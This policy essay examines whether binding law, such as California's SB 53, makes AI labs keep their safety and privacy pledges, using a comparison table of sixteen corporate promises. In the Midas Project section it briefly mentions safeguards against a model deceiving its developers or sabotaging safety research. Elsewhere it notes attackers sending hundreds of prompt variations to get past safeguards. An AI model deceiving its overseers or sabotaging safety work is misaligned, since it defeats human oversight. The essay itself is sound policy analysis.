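American consumer-protection law treats privacy policies in much the same way: the FTC mainly punishes misrepresentation, not weak terms. SB 53 improves on this model because a large lab cannot avoid the law by publishing nothing, and it can be penalized for a first violation. The FTC usually needs an earlier order against a company before it can seek a penalty.

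SB 53 has no equivalent of the FTC's rule on retroactive changes, so in this respect it protects people less. A lab can train a model while its framework promises outside testing, then delete the promise and release the model under the new text. A legislature could close this gap by requiring labs to follow, until a model's release, the framework in force when its training began, though labs would object that tests can become obsolete during a long project.

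Enforcement is also narrower, because only the attorney general can sue for a violation of SB 53. Someone who switched to a lab's products because of its safety promises has no claim under the law, and neither does a rival that spent money keeping similar promises. Under Google's Fitbit commitments, by contrast, app developers and device makers could take disputes to arbitration.

Outsiders would struggle to detect many violations. A lab may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, if it describes what it removed and keeps the full version for five years. It must regularly send summaries of its assessments of internal risks to the state, but these are exempt from public-records requests. SB 53 therefore relies partly on employees to report violations. It protects staff who work on safety incidents if they report to the attorney general, and it requires large labs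 to give them an anonymous internal channel. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

### Why Anthropic has two frameworks

Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

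Keeping the legal framework separate from the voluntary policy makes sense. The legal framework has to cover every subject on the statutory list in language that a court can apply. The voluntary policy also contains forecasts, recommendations to other companies and goals that Anthropic may miss. If these were in the legal document, a late research project could become a violation. The separation also lets Anthropic revise the voluntary policy often without deciding each time whether it has made a "material modification" under state law.

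The drawback of this separation is that readers cannot assume the state will enforce a promise in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 may still apply to that policy, however. The law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor could argue that the policy fits that definition whatever Anthropic calls it. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore be penalised for lying about its voluntary policy, even if it is free to abandon the policy openly.

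### Whether legal force makes promises timid

Critics of this kind of law can argue that it penalizes labs for making stronger promises. Suppose one lab promises an outside test before every release and manages it nine times out of ten. Another promises to "consider" outside testing and does it half the time. The first lab is more careful, but it is the only one that has violated its framework. Its lawyers will want to delete "every", and the next lab to write a framework will copy the second lab's vaguer wording.

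Something like this has happened with privacy policies, where the law firm ArentFox Schiff advises clients to avoid the phrase "we never". Anthropic's decision to keep its more ambitious goals out of its legal framework is also consistent with the argument. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but this is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic blamed competition and the law would have let it keep the commitment in a separate voluntary document.

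One reply is that a promise a lab would not have kept is no great loss. Williams and Freund make a similar point about the pause commitment. If legal risk makes companies write only what they intend to do, employees and governments can plan around what they write. But this reply does not apply to the lab in the example, which meant its promise and nearly always kept it.

Supporters can also point out that a $1 million fine is too small to discourage a large lab from making promises. That is probably true, but the fine is then also too small to make the lab keep an expensive one. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so an attorney general can be lenient when a lab acts in good faith and narrowly misses a commitment. A clearer exemption for misses that a lab promptly reports would help more.

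The better answer is to set a minimum in law, so that a lab cannot escape a duty by wording its policy vaguely. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in May would require the new state office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, with the aim of preventing "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review them every year. Labs would still have reason to be cautious about promising more than the minimum, but the public would depend less on those extra promises. The drawback is that officials would have to decide what good safety practice is while the technology is changing, and a poor standard could make every lab run the same useless test.

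### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), the group claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Midas read the framework as requiring safeguards, at that risk level, against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

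OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the text, and that the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Such disputes are predictable when a company writes the document it must follow. The duty to comply does little to constrain a lab if the lab can settle unclear wording by explaining what it meant when it releases the model. A court might not accept such an explanation, but Midas could not bring the case itself.

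California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over other events. In August he announced an investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the lawsuit on 15 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

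The accusation goes beyond failing to follow a published policy, since a lab could endanger people while complying with its framework. The case is only three weeks old, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. Bonta also appears to want stronger powers. He and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes the bill as enacting "speed limits".

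On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. No fine under these rules is publicly known either.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress could override the state laws with a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

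Members of Congress have since tried to combine an override of state laws with national rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal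 government block dangerous models.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. An override would not necessarily weaken the labs' obligations, because either the FRONTIER Act or the Senate draft could be stricter than SB 53 in important ways. SB 53 does not require an independent audit or let California stop a release.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a Pentagon contract required a lab to abandon a safeguard in its published framework, California might be unable to penalise the lab for agreeing. If Congress overrode the state laws without itself requiring labs to follow their published frameworks, a lab could again ignore its own framework at little legal risk, as long as it did not deceive anyone about it.

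## Which features went with promises that held

No one has yet penalised a lab under the new safety laws, so evidence on whether legal force protects a promise has to come from older cases. Those cases also allow a comparison of legal force with outside checkers, charters and technical limits.

The table covers sixteen pledges that came under real pressure and had a reasonably clear outcome. "Legal force" means that an outsider could fine the company or sue it for damages over a violation, or had to approve any departure from the pledge. An "outside checker" inspected the company's conduct and reported to a regulator or the public. "Charter" covers nonprofit owners, benefit corporations and trusts. A "technical limit" means the company could not have broken the pledge without changing its software.

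| Pledge | Pressure | Legal force | Outside checker | Charter | Technical limit | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp: no sharing of phone numbers for marketing without consent | Sale to Facebook | No | No | No | No | Broken |
| WhatsApp: nobody else can read messages | Sale to Facebook, government demands | No | No | No | Yes | Kept |
| DeepMind Health: patient data never linked to Google | Absorption by Google | No | Yes | No | No | Narrowed |
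| Fitbit in Europe: no health data in Google's ads | Google's advertising business | Yes | Yes | No | No | Kept |
| Facebook: no misleading users about who gets their data | Growth through outside apps | Yes | Yes | No | No | Broken |
| Toysmart: customer data never shared | Insolvency | Yes | No | No | No | Kept |
| RadioShack: customer data never sold | Insolvency | Yes | No | No | No | Broken |
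| Mozilla: Firefox data never sold | Need for advertising income | No | No | Yes | No | Narrowed |
| Signal: almost no user data stored | Court demands | No | No | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Apple in Britain: encrypted iCloud backups | Government order | No | No | No | Yes | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic: no training on consumers' chats by default | Competition for data | No | No | Yes | No | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic: no training on business customers' data | Competition for data | Yes | No | Yes | No | Kept |
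| Anthropic: no storage of some business customers' data | Misuse of stronger models | Yes | No | Yes | No | Narrowed |
| Anthropic: a pause if safeguards are not ready | Competition | No | No | Yes | No | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Pentagon demand | No | No | Yes | No | Kept |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Military demand, competition | No | No | No | No | Withdrawn |

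Some of these entries are close calls. For example, FTC staff thought Facebook's consent order covered WhatsApp's marketing pledge, and the FTC's case against Facebook ended in a settlement, not a verdict. The table leaves out OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control because the charter was itself what OpenAI promised.

### What the counts show

Companies kept six of the sixteen pledges, narrowed three, withdrew four and broke three.

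| Feature | Kept | Narrowed | Withdrawn | Broken | Share kept with the feature | Share kept without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Outside checker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Charter | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 of 7 (43%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Technical limit | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 4 of 13 (31%) |

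Pledges with technical limits have the best record, but there are only three of them. If the six "kept" outcomes were assigned at random among the sixteen pledges, there would be about a 30% chance that at least two of the three pledges with technical limits were kept, and about a 39% chance that at least three of the six with legal force were. Neither result would be surprising if the features made no difference.

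A single case can also change these results. If the count included Twitter's 2011 consent order, which the company violated, the rate for legally binding pledges would fall to 3 of 7 (43%). Toysmart's pledge held largely because Disney paid to end the dispute. If it were counted as non-binding instead, companies would have kept 2 of 5 binding pledges (40%) and 4 of the other 11 (36%), which is almost the same rate.

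Pledges with legal force failed in different ways from those without it. Companies withdrew four of the ten non-binding pledges but none of the six binding ones. They broke two of the binding pledges and only one of the others. A company that can lawfully cancel a promise has little reason to violate it. RadioShack, for example, could not cancel its promise, so it asked a judge for permission to break it.

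Anthropic made five of the seven pledges in the charter group. It kept two, narrowed one and withdrew two, all under the same charter, so the charter cannot explain why the outcomes differed. The figures for outside checkers combine very different arrangements: a trustee with access to Google's records, a panel DeepMind could dissolve, and an accounting firm that mostly reviewed controls Facebook had chosen.

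### DeepMind Health and Fitbit

Comparing similar pledges is more useful than counting dissimilar ones. Google owned both DeepMind Health and Fitbit, and both handled health data. Google kept its Fitbit pledge, which had penalties and a trustee Google could not dismiss on its own. DeepMind's promise to the public had neither, and DeepMind narrowed it.

However, the two promises also differed in scope, which could account for the whole difference in outcome. DeepMind said it would never connect patient data to Google accounts or services, while Google promised only to keep Fitbit data out of its advertising. If Google had made DeepMind's promise about Fitbit data, moving Fitbit users to Google accounts would have broken it. If DeepMind had promised only to keep patient data out of advertising, there would be no public evidence that it broke the promise.

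Google said it would apply the Fitbit advertising rule worldwide, but MobiHealthNews pointed out that the binding text covers only users in the European Economic Area. No violation is publicly known in the United States either, where no trustee checks compliance. Google might have kept the promise even if it had never been binding. It might also apply the European terms to Americans because one set of rules is cheaper to run than two, or there may be violations that nobody has looked hard enough to find.

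### Anthropic's business customers and consumers

Anthropic's consumer and business customers make a closer comparison, because the company, the charter and the date were the same for both. In August 2025 Anthropic changed the training default for consumers but not for business customers. Its commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, state that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists more changes, effective in July 2026, that again apply only to consumer accounts.

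Business customers also have more bargaining power than consumers, and a dispute in 2026 helps to separate the effect of that power from the effect of the contract. Some organisations had zero-retention arrangements, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or the models' answers. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days' storage for anyone using its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to try to get past the safeguards. Staff could read stored conversations only if a system flagged possible serious harm or the customer asked in writing.

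Older models stayed under the old terms, so Anthropic did not have to cancel existing arrangements. But it required customers who wanted a new product to give up zero retention.

Less than three months later, Anthropic offered a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scheme that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls but still lets Anthropic look for misuse. Anthropic developed the scheme with more than 100 customers and, until it was ready, gave eligible customers zero retention on two of the new models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The scheme entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) presented it as a retreat from the June rule.

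The zero-retention arrangements did not prevent the June rule, which probably changed in large part because the customers were important to Anthropic. This suggests that bargaining power also explains part of the difference in 2025. A consumer with an identical contract but no legal department might have fared worse.

### WhatsApp's messages and metadata

WhatsApp encrypted its users' messages but not their phone numbers and usage data. Facebook, which bought the company, received the phone numbers and usage data for advertising, but as far as public evidence shows, it has never been able to read the messages. The users, founders and buyer were the same for both kinds of data.

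Encryption may not be the only reason WhatsApp messages stayed private. Facebook had owned WhatsApp for about eighteen months when WhatsApp finished encrypting messages, and it could have stopped the project if it had been determined to read them. Facebook may have decided that it could do without the messages because phone numbers were enough to match accounts. Reading private conversations would also have caused more outrage than matching accounts. In 2021, millions of people downloaded rival apps just because they believed Facebook would read their messages.

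Once in place, though, the encryption made the promise much harder to break. WhatsApp could start sharing phone numbers by rewriting its terms, but to read messages it would have to tamper with the software or the keys and risk being caught. Apple's retreat in Britain was also visible, because Apple could not secretly hand over files it could not read.

### Fitbit's advertising rule and its separate accounts

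Google's rule against using health data in ads and its separate Fitbit accounts involve the same product and the same legal document. As far as anyone knows, Google has kept health data out of its ads, but it has closed the separate accounts. Kerns (2026), in *Google Health no longer lets users log in with Fitbit*, reports that a September update removed the old login. Google had warned users of this since 2022.

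The commitments in the European Commission's decision ban the use of protected data in advertising whichever account holds it, but they anticipate the move to Google accounts and do not oblige Google to maintain the old ones. Cost may matter too, because running two account systems takes engineers and money every year, while the advertising rule mainly requires Google to forgo revenue it never had.

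Google never promised to keep the accounts permanently, so this compares a promise with something users may have expected. It therefore shows only that binding terms protect what they mention, and even those terms may contain exceptions. The commitments let Google take steps to obey the law, prevent fraud or "improve user privacy or security". Advertising would be hard to justify under that clause, but a company could defend many other changes as security improvements.

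### Why the sample may mislead

Kept promises rarely produce news stories or court files. Suppose 100 companies come under pressure, and 80 keep their pledges while 20 break them. If journalists and courts document half of the broken pledges but only one in twenty of the kept ones, a researcher will find ten broken pledges and four kept ones. The researcher would then estimate that companies under pressure break 71% of their pledges, when the true figure is 20%.

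This bias may also distort the comparison between features. Consent orders produce assessments, hearings and public complaints, so violations of them are easier to find than violations of a promise made in a blog post. This could make legal force look less effective than it is.

Regulators also tend to bind the companies and promises they trust least. Facebook came under its 2012 order because the FTC had already accused it of misleading users. The European Commission accepted the Fitbit commitments only after Google significantly improved an earlier offer. If binding pledges were more likely to fail to begin with, a 50% success rate could be much higher than the rate would have been without the law.

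The opposite bias arises when companies accept binding terms that are easy for them to keep. Google had ruled out using Fitbit data for ads before anyone required it to. It said its legal commitments "build on assurances we have made since the beginning", according to Courthouse News. If Google never intended to use the data, the case may make regulation look effective even though Google would have kept the promise anyway. No one can tell from these cases which bias is larger.

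The sixteen pledges are not independent tests either, because Anthropic made five of them and Google or a company it owned made three. The table also leaves out promises that have never faced serious pressure, such as Apple's design for private AI requests and the independence of Anthropic's trust. These may turn out to be stronger or weaker than the promises in the table.

A promise that has been kept so far can still be broken later. In early 2025, WhatsApp's pledge to carry no advertising would have counted as kept for more than a decade, but WhatsApp announced ads that June. The Fitbit commitments still have four years to run.

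### Competition as another explanation

A company may keep a promise because its customers could go elsewhere, even if neither the law nor the software forces it to. Yifei Wang (2026), in *Competition and Privacy*, tested a related idea using a change in Chinese censorship. Many people in China reached blocked foreign apps through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a user is connecting from. In January 2017 the government restricted VPNs, and by March 2018 all 49 leading VPN apps that Wang tracked had disappeared from Apple's Chinese app store. As a result, Chinese chat and news apps lost foreign rivals, while banking and weather apps were largely unaffected.

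Wang counted the permissions requested by more than 300,000 versions of Android apps, such as access to a phone's location or contacts. The study compared apps in 22 categories where foreign rivals were blocked with apps in 66 categories where they were not. It gave more weight to comparison apps whose requests had followed a similar trend before the rule, then measured how far the two groups diverged afterwards.

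Apps that lost rivals requested 3.05% more permissions than the comparison group. The increase was 5.44% in the categories where competition fell most, and too small to distinguish from chance in categories where the blocked apps had never been popular. The increase remained when Wang divided permissions by the number of screens in each app, a rough measure of how much the app does, so new features do not seem to explain it.

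Stricter government control of the internet could have affected some app categories more than others, so Wang compared two kinds of news app under the same regulations. Apps covering national and world news, which had competed with blocked foreign newspapers, increased their requests for sensitive permissions by 7.57%. Regional news apps increased theirs much less, and that increase could have been due to chance.

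The change was also larger among apps that had been less intrusive. These apps had competed most closely with foreign apps, which generally asked for less data. This suggests that some companies respect privacy mainly while a rival does too.

The evidence on competition is mixed. ZEW's *Apps in Less Competitive Markets Collect More User Data* describes a study with similar results, in which apps with large shares of concentrated markets were more likely to collect data. But Wei and Mallampalli found that Android apps facing more competition requested more permissions, and that higher-priced apps requested fewer. One possible reason is that strong competition pushes prices towards zero and leaves developers dependent on data. Wang's study gives better evidence about cause, because the government removed the rival apps for reasons unrelated to app privacy. But it measured requests for access,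 not broken promises, and the average effect was only about one extra permission per app.

Competition could explain several outcomes in the table. WhatsApp's users found it hard to leave a service their friends used. Consumers unhappy with Anthropic's new default found similar defaults at the other large AI companies, while business customers could get a no-training promise elsewhere. But competition cannot explain why WhatsApp protected messages but shared metadata, because the same service did both in the same market.

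It also helps only when customers value the promise. A bank choosing an AI model may reject a lab that trains on its documents, but it gains little if a lab delays a dangerous model, and may prefer a rival that releases one sooner.

### How far the lesson carries to AI safety

Three of the sixteen pledges concern military uses or catastrophic risks, and none of the three was legally binding, so the table has no example of a binding safety promise that came under pressure. Applying the privacy cases to safety therefore means reasoning by analogy, and the two kinds of promise differ in important ways.

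The public has no contract with an AI lab, but in practice this is a smaller disadvantage than it seems. Users can leave a service that misuses their data, but they can only sometimes sue. The 1.6 million patients in the DeepMind case could not sue as a group, and Fitbit owners cannot use the dispute procedure in Google's commitments. Regulators, who do not need a contract with the company, enforced many of the privacy promises that mattered. A legislature can give an attorney general the same role for safety, as California has done. Large customers could also write safety conditions into their own contracts, although these would mostly protect the customers themselves.

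A more serious difference is how much each company gives up by keeping its promise. The Fitbit commitments deny Google one use of one kind of data, while a lab that paused could lose its position in the whole industry. If a delay reduced a year's sales by 5%, a lab with $2 billion in annual revenue would lose $100 million, a hundred times California's maximum fine for one violation. A larger fine would help, but a lab may still choose to pay it if it expects a pause to put it permanently behind. A rule for every leading lab would work better, though it would also have to cover foreign labs or include an agreement with their governments.

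A promise not to sell data can stay the same for decades, but the right safeguard for an AI model may change within months, so labs need some freedom to revise their policies. But a promise can specify the aim and leave the method open. Under the Fitbit commitments, Google may change the technology that separates health data from advertising, with the trustee's supervision, but it needs the European Commission's permission to change the aim itself. A lab could likewise be free to update its tests but need outside approval to accept more risk.

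Anthropic's June 2026 storage rule shows why some flexibility is necessary. The company had promised certain customers that it would not keep their data, then concluded that it needed the data to detect misuse of stronger models. A permanent ban on storage would have protected privacy but reduced safety somewhat. The later scheme was meant to provide both, and Anthropic negotiated it with the customers to whom it had made the promise, whereas the public has no comparable role when a lab revises a safety promise.

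The hardest difference to overcome is that people can often check a data promise against a record, while whether a model is "safe enough" is a judgement. A log can show whether someone in advertising opened Fitbit users' health data, but competent evaluators may look at the same tests and disagree about whether a model's remaining dangers are acceptable.

Outsiders can still easily check some parts of a safety promise, such as whether the lab ran the promised tests, waited for the results before release, and published them. These checks are not enough, because a company can follow its procedures while the harm continues, as Facebook's assessments showed. A lab can also promise to let someone independent make the safety judgement. Outsiders can then check whether the lab obeyed the decision, though they cannot check in advance whether it will be correct.
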